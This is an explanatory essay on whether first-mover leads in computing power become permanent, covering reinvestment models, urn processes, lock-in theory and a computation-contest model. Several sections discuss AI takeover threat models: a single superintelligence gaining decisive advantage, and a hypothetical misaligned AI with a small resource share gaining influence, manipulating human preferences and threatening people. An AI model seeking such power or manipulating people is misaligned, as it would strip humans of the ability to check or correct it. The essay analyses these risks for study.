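# First-mover advantage in races for computing power, and whether hard problems lock it in

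## The argument and the terms it uses

Computing power, or compute for short, is the number of operations an agent can run in a given time. The term also covers the chips, electricity and buildings that supply those operations. The first-mover argument is roughly that agents use computing power to earn rewards and use the rewards to get more computing power, so whoever first gets far enough ahead stays ahead for good. Researchers have discussed versions of this argument for Bitcoin miners, AI companies, rival states and hypothetical AI systems that compete with one another.

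Suppose two companies compete for a series of prizes. Company A owns 20 machines and company B owns 10 identical ones. Each prize goes to whichever company first solves a puzzle by trying out possible answers. The prizes are worth 12 new machines in total, and both companies spend all their winnings on machines once the series is over. If A wins two-thirds of the total, in line with its share of the machines, it buys 8 and B buys 4. A now has 28 machines and B has 14, so A is still twice as large as B. However many times they repeat the series, the expected split between them stays the same.

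If A takes three-quarters of the winnings, it buys 9 machines and B buys 3, which brings the totals to 29 and 13. A's share of all machines rises from 66.7 to 69.0 percent, so it enters the next series with a slightly bigger edge. If A instead gets only 7 of the 12 new machines, it finishes with 27 to B's 15, and its share falls to 64.3 percent, though it is still well ahead.

Whether spending rewards on more computing power widens a lead depends on how the reward per machine changes as an agent adds machines. Under proportional returns, each agent's reward is proportional to its computing power, so reinvestment doesn't change the expected split. Under increasing returns, each machine earns more when its owner has more of them, so reinvestment widens the lead.

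An agent's share is its computing power divided by the total that all agents in the race hold. Share and absolute amount can move in opposite directions. When A took three-quarters of the winnings, B went from 10 machines to 13, but its share fell from 33.3 to 31.0 percent. Share matters in a race with one prize, but if a task needs a fixed amount of computation, such as training an AI model of a given size, the absolute amount matters instead, and an agent with a tiny share may still have plenty.

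### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Computing power earns rewards.
2. Its holders can turn those rewards into more computing power.
3. The larger holder gains faster than the smaller one.
4. Rivals cannot catch up by copying the leader or by finding cheaper methods.
5. Beyond some stake, the holder can keep rivals out.

Therefore the first agent to reach that stake stays in control.

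"Faster" in premise 3 means faster in proportion to size. When A bought 8 machines and B bought 4, A gained more machines, but each company grew by 40 percent. A grew faster only when it bought 9 machines and B bought 3, because A then grew by 45 percent and B by 30 percent.

Zeng and Zuo (2019), in *The Matthew Effect in Computation Contests*, model the first three premises mathematically. Their examples of reinvestment are research groups whose results attract more researchers and funds, and Bitcoin miners who spend their coins on more machines. They conclude that the largest player would gradually dominate the whole system. But premise 4 holds in their model because they assume that no player has a trick for solving the puzzle and that everyone must try candidates one after another. Outside such a model, a rival whose method is ten times as efficient can do with 10 machines what the leader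 does with 100.

The first three premises produce a growing lead, and premises 4 and 5 are needed to turn it into lock-in. Lock-in is the state in which rivals cannot undo a lead by any means open to them, so that it persists without further luck. A growing lead is not enough because the leader's share can keep rising and still level off below the point where it controls anything. Rivals can also carry on at a small scale and wait for the leader to blunder. Premise 3 is unnecessary if an agent starts with a decisive stake, a holding so large that rivals can no longer stop it even by acting together, because that agent does not need to grow faster than anyone.

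### Four claims that often run together

The claim that the winner of a computing race will take everything can mean that someone will dominate, that the first mover will dominate, that the lead will last a long time, or that it will be permanent. Evidence for one of these may only weakly support the next.

Increasing returns are a reason to expect that one firm will dominate a market, but they are a much poorer guide to which firm it will be. The economist Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but in principle that could be any of the competitors. The economist W. Brian Arthur took up the problem in the 1980s. According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile, *W. Brian Arthur*, he treated the growth of a market as a process in which small random events steer it towards one firm or another. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies,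 Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them, and showed that chance can lock an economy into a path that is neither predictable in advance nor necessarily efficient. The institute's examples of firms that got ahead and went on to dominate are Facebook, which entered its market after Myspace, and Google, which entered after Yahoo and AltaVista.

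A first-mover advantage is a gain that comes from being early, and it may be temporary. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, listed four things that help late entrants. Late entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's investments. They also enter when much of the uncertainty about the technology and the market has gone. Company B, for instance, can see which machines A buys and which ones disappoint, then order next year's model. Abrupt changes in technology give late entrants new ways to enter the market, and inertia can stop the incumbent from adapting when conditions change. In a later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Montgomery and Lieberman objected to writing that treats first-mover advantages as "essentially automatic".

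How long a lead lasts depends mostly on diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods and capabilities to others through copying, publication, trade or independent discovery. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out two views about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the early lead erodes, and the only real uncertainty is how quickly. In the second, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader entrench itself. The historical record favours the first view. A blog post about the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives Britain's machinery monopoly and America's dominance in semiconductors as examples of leads that diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns wore away. It adds that many observers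 saw the same pattern in January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model, which appeared to match American systems at a fraction of the cost. But the post also warns that rivals can catch up in what their best systems can do without catching up in wealth.

Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. His definition excludes large outside shocks and covers only "relevant strategic timescales", so it describes a lead that is long and hard to reverse, which is a weaker claim than permanence. The study's preface, however, calls falling behind "essentially permanent". No historical record could establish permanence, since every record is finite. An argument for it has to explain why everything rivals might try would fail.

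### Why computing power, and why the stakes are high

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, along with skilled people to put the three together. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why computing power stands out among these. The general performance of large models improves predictably as developers use more of it. Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, takes very large amounts, and running many copies of the finished model takes more. Computing power is also easier to keep from others. Any number of people can use the same algorithm or dataset at once, and it's hard to stop them from passing it on, whereas a chip in use in one company's data centre is unavailable to everyone else, and its owner can physically restrict access to it. If any input to AI can support a lasting lead, a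 stock of chips is therefore a more likely candidate than an idea that may leak within months.

Computing power alone doesn't determine the result, though. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms raise capabilities without extra investment. Their example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors used about as much data and computing power as had been available before. Some specialised systems also perform impressively on far less computing power than the leading general ones use.

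The question belongs to the study of catastrophic risk because one AI system, company or state might gain control that nobody can check. Outsiders could then no longer correct its errors or resist its abuses, and if the lead were permanent, they would never regain that ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes a "singleton" future in which a single superintelligent machine acquires such an advantage. Sytsma separates the capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so. The distinction matters because unchecked control is dangerous even when the first holder means well, since intentions and the people in charge can change.

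Belief in the argument can also do damage, whether or not it is sound. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also writing for RAND, warn that an all-out race towards AGI poses serious national security risks for the United States. They attribute such a race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage.

### How the cost of a problem grows

Computing power is only worth as much as the problems it can solve, and some problems become expensive very quickly. Computational complexity theory is the study of how the resources a problem requires grow with its size. Size, usually written *n*, might be the number of digits in a number or the number of cities on a delivery route. If the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, the cost is polynomial, and computer scientists generally regard the problem as feasible.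 If it grows like 2ⁿ, the cost is exponential, and they generally regard the problem as intractable. The gap opens early:

| Size *n* | Steps if cost is *n*² | Steps if cost is 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Exponential running times often come from brute-force search, which means trying every possibility in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of a logical formula with *n* statements, each of which may be true or false. The obvious way to find out whether any combination of true and false statements makes the whole formula true is to check all 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional statement doubles the work.

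The labels "polynomial" and "exponential" are rough guides to how fast a method runs. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, notes that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but much faster in practice than a polynomial method taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. He adds that such cases are rare enough for theorists to tolerate.

A second caution is that an agent may find its everyday problems far easier than their official classification suggests. The standard measure of difficulty is the worst case, the largest number of steps a method needs on any input of a given size. The logical-formula problem is very hard by that measure, as far as anyone knows, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it among the problems that known methods solve in polynomial time for many of the inputs people care about. Designers of secret codes need problems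 that are hard in the typical case, because a code that is hard to break only in rare cases gives little protection. Aaronson reports that almost all complexity theorists believe such problems exist, though nobody has proved it.

A complexity barrier is a limit set by the amount of computation a problem requires. The difficulty of manufacturing advanced chips also holds competitors back, but it is a barrier to entry. A government could raise or lower it by changing its trade rules, though this would not change the amount of computation a problem requires.

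### Three effects of difficulty

Different writers have claimed that hard problems amplify a lead, reduce it, or protect weaker parties. Zeng and Zuo argue that they amplify it. They calculate that when a puzzle has only one correct answer, a player with twice its rival's computing power wins three-quarters of the time (the 9-to-3 split in the example of companies A and B) instead of two-thirds. This extra advantage shrinks toward zero as the number of correct answers grows.

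Takahashi argues that hard problems make a lead in computing power less valuable. Agents gain an advantage by predicting what others will do, and the computing power a prediction requires usually rises steeply with the number of things it has to take into account. More computing power therefore yields only what he calls "logarithmic utility". If the computing power required grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem, an agent that can handle a problem of size 50 needs 1,024 times as much to handle one of size 60. He allows that a lucky, temporary lead could become decisive before others catch up.

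The idea that difficulty protects the weak comes from cryptography. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps. Recovering the original numbers from the product appears to take vastly more, and Aaronson describes this conjectured gap as the basis of most cryptography used on the internet when he was writing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, very probably nobody today could factor certain numbers of around 400 digits, even with any combination of existing machines and methods. If so, someone with 90 percent of the world's computing power is no more able to factor those numbers than someone with 10 percent.

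"Difficulty" means something different in each of these claims. For Zeng and Zuo it is how rare correct answers are, for Takahashi it is how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and in cryptography it is how much more computation it takes to solve a puzzle than to make one. All three can be present in the same rivalry. Company A might win more than its share of the prizes, see only slightly further ahead than company B despite its extra machines, and still be unable to decrypt B's messages.

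## When a larger share of computing power earns more than its share

Premise 3 is that the larger holder gains faster in proportion to its size. A single exponent can describe the main ways this might hold or fail. Suppose each agent's reward is proportional to *x*ᵍ, where *x* is its computing power. An agent with computing power *x* facing a rival with *y* then receives the fraction *x*ᵍ / (*x*ᵍ + *y*ᵍ) of the total reward. If the prize is indivisible, that fraction is the agent's chance of winning it.

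Returns are proportional when *g* equals 1 and increasing when it is above 1. When *g* is below 1, returns are diminishing, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Company A, with 20 machines to B's 10, took 9 of the 12 new machines in one earlier example and 7 in another. Those splits correspond to exponents of about 1.6 and 0.5. *g* might be above 1 if a company gets cheaper chips by placing large orders. It might be below 1 if the company has already built on the sites with the cheapest electricity and has to put its next data centre where electricity costs more.

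### One round and ten rounds

Suppose a leader has 60 machines and a rival has 40. At *g* = 0.5, the formula compares the square roots of their holdings, 7.75 and 6.32, and the leader gets 55 percent of the reward. At *g* = 1, the leader gets 60 percent. At *g* = 2, the formula compares the squares, 3,600 and 1,600, and the leader gets 69 percent.

Now let them reinvest. Suppose each round's reward equals the number of machines already in existence, so that the total doubles every time, and that both agents spend everything they win on machines. The leader's share then develops as follows:

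| Exponent | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.5 | 60% | 57.5% | 55.7% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| *g* = 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| *g* = 2 | 60% | 64.6% | 70.8% | 91.3% | 99.7% |

The rival in the last row never loses a machine. It grows from 40 machines to about 340, while the total grows from 100 to 102,400. In the tenth round, the rival wins about 2 of the 51,200 new machines.

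Luck plays no part in the table's results, because the agents divide every reward exactly according to the formula. In many contests, though, one side takes the whole prize, so a run of early wins can change the rest of the race.

### Proportional returns and the Pólya urn

The standard model of luck under proportional returns is an urn of coloured balls. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* recounts that the mathematician George Pólya introduced it to describe, among other things, the spread of infectious disease. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the balls are machines and the colours are their owners, each draw is a contest for one more machine, and an owner's chance of winning equals its share of the machines.

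If an urn starts with two white balls and one black, white's expected share stays at two-thirds, but its actual share wanders at first and then settles. A white first draw raises it from 66.7 to 75 percent, while a black one lowers it to 50. Once the urn holds 3,000 balls, a single draw moves a two-thirds share by at most about 0.02 of a percentage point. *The three faces of entropy for complex systems* (2017) describes this by treating the urn at any later moment as a new urn that starts with more balls, so each draw counts for less. Later draws are therefore too weak to undo early luck.

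The final share is random, and the starting balls determine the odds. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, according to *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014). *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives the general result that the final share follows a Beta distribution set by the starting numbers. With two white balls and one black, the chance that white's final share is below *s* is *s*². White ends below one-half with probability 1/4, so the initial leader keeps a majority with probability 3/4.

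Neither colour ever disappears. Black's share might settle at 5 percent, but black will still come up in about one draw in twenty indefinitely. Proportional returns can preserve a lead permanently without letting the leader exclude its rival.

The safety of a lead depends heavily on how large the prizes are relative to what the competitors already own. If A has 20 machines and B has 10, the ratio is still 2 to 1, but a prize of one machine now changes it less, and A's chance of keeping a majority in the long run rises from 75 to about 97 percent. A first mover that has accumulated a large stock before the contests begin is therefore much safer than one with the same share of a small stock.

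Large prizes have the opposite effect. If the winner of each round takes a prize as big as all existing machines put together, every prize moves the shares by a large amount. The shares can't settle in the middle, and one side ends up with practically everything, even though returns are exactly proportional. Because the expected share still doesn't change, an agent that starts with two-thirds of the machines has a two-thirds chance of being that side, and the agent that starts behind has a one-third chance. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) covers prizes that change in size over time and distinguishes dominance, where one side's share becomes negligible, from monopoly, where that side stops winning altogether.

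### Increasing returns and monopoly

When *g* is above 1 and each prize is a single machine, monopoly has probability one, meaning that after some point a single agent wins every prize. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, credits this result to Khanin and Khanin, who introduced an equivalent process as a model of how neurons grow.

The proof gives each agent its own random clock. An agent with *j* machines waits an average of 1/*j*ᵍ for its next one, so its average wait gets shorter as it grows. The agent whose clock rings first wins the next prize, and one can show that this reproduces the contest exactly. If *g* is 2 and an agent starts with one machine, its average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65. The agent would therefore acquire infinitely many machines in a finite time. So would its rival, but the two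 finishing times are random and the chance of an exact tie is zero. When the faster agent finishes, all the prizes have been won, and the slower agent has won only a finite number of them.

If *g* is 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Neither agent finishes in a finite time, so both keep winning.

The proof shows that one agent gets a monopoly, but luck helps decide which one. If the leader starts with two machines to its rival's one and *g* = 2, it has about an 88 percent chance of becoming the monopolist. Under proportional returns, its chance of keeping even a majority was 75 percent, so increasing returns favour the first mover. However, the agent that started behind still gets the monopoly in about one case in eight.

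Oliveira also studied how quickly this happens. He describes a race in which a clear leader takes a long time to emerge but then usually stays in front. If the agents already own a large number of machines and one has 52 percent, its share will very probably never fall to 51 percent. But the chance that the eventual loser collects more than *n* machines falls only in proportion to *n*¹⁻ᵍ when *n* is large. Making that event ten times rarer requires an *n* ten times larger if *g* = 2, but ten billion times larger if *g* = 1.1. So when returns increase only slightly, the outcome the theorem predicts can come long after any real race has ended.

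The theorem also depends on what happens at enormous sizes. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) extends it to cases where the feedback itself is random, and monopoly still has probability zero or one, depending on whether the sum of the waits is finite. The early terms of the sum don't affect whether it is finite. If *g* were 2 for the first million machines and 1 from then on, monopoly would never occur, although by then one agent might be so far ahead that the other hardly mattered. Finding increasing returns among today's companies therefore doesn't prove that they lead to monopoly, because the returns may level off later.

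With diminishing returns the shares even out, but one agent may still stay ahead permanently, depending on *g*. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* describes a dividing line at *g* = 1/2. When *g* is between 1/2 and 1, one agent eventually takes the lead and never loses it, even as its share approaches one-half. When *g* is 1/2 or below, no agent keeps the lead forever.

### Arthur's theory of lock-in

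Arthur first set out his theory in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), six years before the published article. In his model, two equally common types of customer arrive one at a time in random order. One type naturally prefers technology A and the other technology B, but both value a technology more when more people have already chosen it.

Suppose each customer values their preferred technology, A or B, at 10 and the other at 6, and every earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. While the two are close, customers follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each customer. Once A is five adopters ahead, even customers who prefer B find A more valuable, so everyone chooses A from then on. The same happens to B if it gets five ahead. On average, it takes 25 customers for one technology to get that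 far ahead. If A starts with a lead of two, it wins 70 percent of the time.

Arthur compares this with diminishing returns, where a technology loses appeal as more people adopt it. His example is hydroelectric power, because builders use up the best dam sites first. Customers then turn to whichever technology is behind, and the market ends up evenly split regardless of the order in which customers arrive. He also considers increasing returns that run out, where both technologies can survive if learning stops improving them after a while.

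In Arthur's theory, "lock-in" means that small taxes and subsidies no longer change what people choose. In the example, when A is exactly five ahead, a subsidy of 2 would win back B's natural customers, but a hundred adopters later the subsidy would have to exceed 101. Arthur accepts that a large subsidy can still shift the market and drive out the dominant technology. A rival with enough money might therefore break this kind of lock-in, whereas the first-mover argument requires a stronger kind that no rival can break.

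Arthur also assumes that nobody owns the technologies and anyone can use them, and he rules out strategic manipulation. His model therefore suits a contest between two standards better than one between two companies, since a company can cut its prices, copy a rival's product or buy the rival.

Arthur's historical examples, of which the QWERTY keyboard is the best known, have attracted much criticism. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming, and employers, typists and teachers then settled on his layout. Arthur calls it "manifestly inefficient for modern touch-typing". He also suggests that petrol cars beat steam cars because one or two petrol designs were better between 1896 and 1898, although steam might have been preferable with equal development.

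Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that such stories mix three claims, which they illustrate with the contest between the VHS and Beta home video formats. If the formats were equally good, the winner may have been decided by chance, but no harm followed. If Beta proved better only later, people may regret the choice, but they made no mistake given what they knew. The strongest claim is that people ended up with VHS even though they could have known at the time that Beta was better and had a workable way to choose it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only this last case would be a market failure, and that it is very hard to establish. They dispute that VHS was inferior, and they call the QWERTY case "highly problematic". Defenders of path dependence reject their account of the facts.

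The criticism only partly weakens the first-mover argument, which requires an early lead to last but doesn't require the leader to be worse than its rivals. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects. Their more relevant point is that waste gives people a reason to look for an alternative. The economist Paul David, for instance, repeated a claim that typists who retrain on a better keyboard recover the cost within ten days. If that were true, an employer could profit from retraining its staff without waiting for others to do the same. Rivals of a leading AI company would have a similar motive, so an argument for lock-in has to show why their attempts would fail.

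### Faster growth without increasing returns

A leader may grow faster for reasons unrelated to its size, such as better managers or lower taxes, so a widening lead does not prove increasing returns. Suppose one company's computing power doubles every year while another's grows by 80 percent. The ratio between them rises by a factor of 2/1.8, or about 1.11, each year. The ratio would take about 22 years to grow tenfold, and by then the faster company would have multiplied its computing power almost four million times. Limits on chips, electricity or money would probably slow that growth long before then.

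In the table for *g* = 2, where the total also doubles each round, the ratio between the agents grows tenfold in fewer than six rounds. But here the gap in growth rates widens too. In the first round the leader grows by 115 percent and the rival by 77 percent, but by the fifth the rival grows by only 19 percent.

If the companies exchanged all their machines, the result would show whether growth depends on size or management. If it depends on size, the company that now has more machines would grow faster. If it depends on management, the better-run company would still grow faster and eventually overtake the other. A difference in growth rates that doesn't depend on size therefore favours the fastest grower, which may well be a latecomer.

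An early start can also become a growing lead when two agents follow the same path and growth speeds up. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, applies this idea to national economies. Suppose an economy takes four years to double, then two years, then one, then six months. A second economy follows the same path two years behind. The leader is twice as large as the follower after six years, 2.8 times as large after seven, and 4.8 times as large after seven and a half. If the doubling time were constant, the ratio would not change. Davidson argues that if growth accelerated for long enough, one country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output. According to Forethought's summary of the essay, the leading country would have to try hard to do this.

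### Copying the leader's strategy

One reason to doubt premise 3 is that agents can imitate each other. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this idea precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory, where one player in a symmetric game can sometimes use a winning strategy meant for the other. Christiano imagines that an AI system with goals hostile to human interests controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent one. The humans could then divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, and by symmetry they should end up with 99 percent of the influence.

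This is close to a claim that returns are proportional, but it guarantees a proportional return only to the larger holder. Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies "but not the other way around". A company with 20 machines can run them as two operations of 10, so it can do twice over whatever a company with 10 can do. This also lets it avoid diminishing returns that come from its size, such as slow management. A company with 10 machines cannot copy a strategy that needs 15 at once, so it can keep its share by imitation only if the leader's strategy also works on a smaller scale.

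Christiano's argument is formally based on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares of the prize always add up to one. Taylor describes a game in which the players who choose the most popular action share the prize. A majority coalition can pick an action at random and have all its members choose it, which guarantees that it will be the most popular. Outsiders can only guess which action the coalition picked, so if there are 100 possible actions, an outsider guesses correctly 1 percent of the time. A coalition of 60 players out of 100 would take nearly the whole prize, although its members are no more capable than anyone else. Taylor concludes that no good general strategy exists for coalitions smaller than a majority.

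Even a majority may not be able to copy a rival. Taylor points out that an agent must know something about a strategy to imitate it, and that the best move often depends on circumstances such as location. A company can do well by building next to a dam, but its competitors may not have one nearby. Wei Dai, replying to Christiano's post, raised a similar worry about strategies that humans cannot see or understand. Christiano answered that copying each move is unnecessary if one's own AI can use the same procedure for finding good moves. Dai compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman program, where the human may know that the program is gaining better positions but can match it only by handing every decision to another program.

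Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The one he considers most important is that people might learn to build capable AI systems without learning to give those systems the goals people want. Building a very capable AI would then be a good strategy only for someone happy with whatever goals it had. Others concern human weaknesses. People need food and a habitable environment, which a machine could threaten, and other agents can manipulate what people want. Human groups may also find it harder to coordinate than AI systems whose goals are easy to write down and combine.

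Agents also differ in how much they reinvest. If the AI in Christiano's example devoted everything to long-run influence and humans devoted only a tenth of their resources to it, the AI would end up with roughly 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. Similarly, a company that spends its profits on chips would gain computing power relative to one with identical technology that pays them out as dividends.

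Several of these exceptions help the smaller side. In one of Christiano's cases, agents with 1 percent of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The agents with the other 99 percent cannot copy the threat because they have more to lose. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, observed that Taylor's argument requires one player's gain to be another's loss, whereas real rivals can destroy value or benefit from each other's work. A small group can let larger ones spend resources on reducing a shared danger and still benefit just as much.

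Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason from. He adds that in practice a large coalition of humans would not have to rely on copying, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful.

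## Hard search problems and the contest model that ends in dominance

In Zeng and Zuo's model, presented at the World Wide Web Conference, a larger company earns more per machine even if everyone pays the same price for identical machines. The advantage comes from how the players search.

The model is a computation contest, in which players search for a solution by computing and the first to find one takes the reward. All players search the same finite list of candidate answers. They cannot tell which candidates are promising, so each player checks them in its own random order, without repeats. Players do not share which candidates they have ruled out. A player's computing power is the number of candidates it can check per second.

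### Two players and one correct answer

Suppose the list has 100 candidates and only one is correct. Company A checks two candidates per second and company B checks one, so A needs at most 50 seconds to find the answer and B at most 100.

The correct answer has a 1/2 chance of being in the second half of B's order. In that case B needs more than 50 seconds, and A is certain to win. If the answer is in the first half, A and B will each reach it at a random moment in the first 50 seconds, so they are equally likely to reach it first (leaving ties aside). B therefore wins with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and A with probability 3/4. In general, if the weaker player has power *x*₁ and the stronger has *x*₂, the weaker wins with probability *x*₁/(2*x*₂).

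Researchers usually assume that B would win one-third of the time, in line with its share. *Do the Rich Get Richer?* (2021) gives the standard derivation for Bitcoin. It treats each miner's waiting time as exponentially distributed, so a miner's chance of success in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has already searched. A would then always be twice as likely as B to succeed next and would win two-thirds of the contests. That would be correct here if the players could draw failed candidates again.

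But A and B search without replacement, so each failure improves the odds of the next check. After 25 seconds, A has 50 candidates left and B has 75, so A's next check has a 1/50 chance of success and B's has a 1/75 chance. Since A also makes two checks for each of B's, it is three times as likely as B to win in the next instant. After 40 seconds, it is six times as likely.

### Why a machine earns more in a larger company

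Zeng and Zuo extend the calculation to any number of players. If *xₘ* is the power of the strongest player and there is one correct answer, player *i* wins with probability

*pᵢ* = (*xᵢ*/*xₘ*) ∫₀¹ ∏_{*j*≠*i*} (1 − *xⱼz*/*xₘ*) d*z*

Here *z* is time, measured so that the strongest player reaches the end of its list at *z* = 1. By time *z*, player *j* has checked the fraction *xⱼz*/*xₘ* of its list, so each bracket is the chance that one rival is still looking. The product is the chance that all of *i*'s rivals are still looking, and the integral adds this up over the race. B's only rival is A, so the integral of 1 − *z* gives 1/2. Multiplying by B's relative speed, also 1/2, gives 1/4 again.

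They then prove that returns are increasing, meaning that the reward per unit of computing power, *pᵢ*/*xᵢ*, rises with a player's size. A strong player and a weak one have the same rivals except for each other. At any moment, the weak player is more likely to be still looking, so each of the strong player's machines has better odds of winning than each of the weak player's.

With two players and one answer, this advantage depends only on *r*, the weaker player's computing power divided by the stronger player's. A machine earns 2 − *r* times as much for the stronger player as for the weaker one. That ratio is 1.5 when the stronger player has twice as much power, and it stays below 2 however large the stronger player becomes. If rewards grew with the square of computing power instead, a machine in a company ten times as large would earn ten times as much.

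A better method can therefore cancel the advantage. If A has 20 machines and B has 2, B owns 9.1 percent of the machines but wins only 5 percent of the time. If B finds a way to check candidates twice as fast, it wins 10 percent of the time, slightly more than its share of the machines.

### Pooling

Bitcoin miners often join pools, whose members search together and split the reward. In the model, joining a pool never lowers the members' combined chance of winning, because they can avoid repeating each other's checks.

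Zeng and Zuo assume that pools split rewards in proportion to computing power and look for Nash equilibria, arrangements in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If the strongest player has no more power than all the others combined, a single pool containing everyone is an equilibrium. Suppose there is one correct answer and three players have powers of 3, 2 and 2. In the pool, the strongest player gets 3/7 of the reward, or 42.9 percent. If it left, it would compete against a pool with power 4 and win only 37.5 percent of the time. A weaker player gets 28.6 percent in the pool and would win 20 percent of the time if it left.

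If the strongest player has more power than the others combined, the others form a pool and it stays out. With powers of 5, 2 and 2, the strongest player wins 60 percent of the time against the pool, but would get only 55.6 percent by joining it. The two weaker players get 20 percent each by pooling. If one of them left, all three would compete alone, and the one that left would win 17.3 percent of the time.

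It is also an equilibrium for everyone to stay alone, because a player who opens a pool that nobody else joins is still alone. The theorem therefore shows that large pools can be stable, but it doesn't show that players will form them. The table compares the two arrangements:

| Powers | Player | Share of power | Expected reward if all stay alone | Expected reward with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
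| 3, 2, 2 | Strongest | 42.9% | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| 3, 2, 2 | Each of the others | 28.6% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| 5, 2, 2 | Strongest | 55.6% | 65.3% | 60.0% |
| 5, 2, 2 | Each of the others | 22.2% | 17.3% | 20.0% |

Zeng and Zuo conclude that pooling could strengthen the Matthew effect, the tendency of the rich to get richer, because one pool or player always has more than half of the power in the equilibrium they identify. This is true of control over the search, which matters for Bitcoin because a majority could manipulate the ledger. But in both examples pooling reduces the strongest player's reward. When all three players join one pool, each gets a share of the reward equal to its share of the power, so reinvestment no longer increases the strongest player's share.

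### More correct answers

The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of correct answers increases. With powers of 2 and 1, the stronger player's chance of winning changes as follows:

| Correct answers | Stronger player's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 70.8% (17/24) |
| 3 | 69.4% |
| 10 | 67.4% |
| Proportional returns | 66.7% |

When there are many correct answers, someone finds one before anyone has ruled out much of the list. On average, A has checked about 42 percent of its list when the contest ends if there is one correct answer, but about 6 percent if there are ten, so with ten the search is still close to sampling with replacement. Zeng and Zuo prove that the gap between a player's chance of winning and its share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of correct answers.

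Their general formula, Theorem 9, contains a misprint. With *n* correct answers, the chance of winning should be

*pᵢ* = *n* (*xᵢ*/*xₘ*) ∫₀¹ (1 − *xᵢz*/*xₘ*)ⁿ⁻¹ ∏_{*j*≠*i*} (1 − *xⱼz*/*xₘ*)ⁿ d*z*

but the printed version leaves out the *n* at the front. For two correct answers and powers of 1 and 2, the printed formula gives chances of 7/48 and 17/48, which add up to only one-half. With the missing factor they become 7/24 and 17/24, which add up to one. The factor does appear in the probability density that the paper gives just below the theorem, so the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

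In the paper's subtitle, *High Difficulty May Lead to 51% Dominance*, "difficulty" has to mean that there are few correct answers, not just that the search takes a long time. Finding one correct answer among a billion candidates takes ten million times as long as finding one among 100, yet A wins 75 percent of the time in both cases. If a thousand of the billion candidates are correct, the players still need about a million checks between them, but A's chance of winning is almost exactly two-thirds.

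### How quickly reinvestment widens the lead

Suppose A starts with power 2 and B with power 1, each contest has one correct answer, and both spend all their winnings on computing power. Let *r* be B's power divided by A's. In the average case, B gets *r*/2 of each reward and A gets the rest, so B adds *r*/(2 − *r*) units of power for each unit A adds. B would have to add *r* units to keep the ratio constant. Because *r*/(2 − *r*) is less than *r* as long as B has less power than A, *r* falls.

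If each reward is small compared with what the players already own, one can treat growth as continuous and solve for the path. The quantity *r*²*x*₂/(1 − *r*) then stays constant, where *x*₂ is A's power. At the start *r* is 1/2 and *x*₂ is 2, so the constant is 1. The players' holdings develop as follows:

| B's share | B's power | A's power | Total compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
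| 25% | 2 | 6 | 2.7 times |
| 20% | 3 | 12 | 5 times |
| 10% | 8 | 72 | 27 times |
| 5% | 18 | 342 | 120 times |
| 1% | 98 | 9,702 | about 3,270 times |

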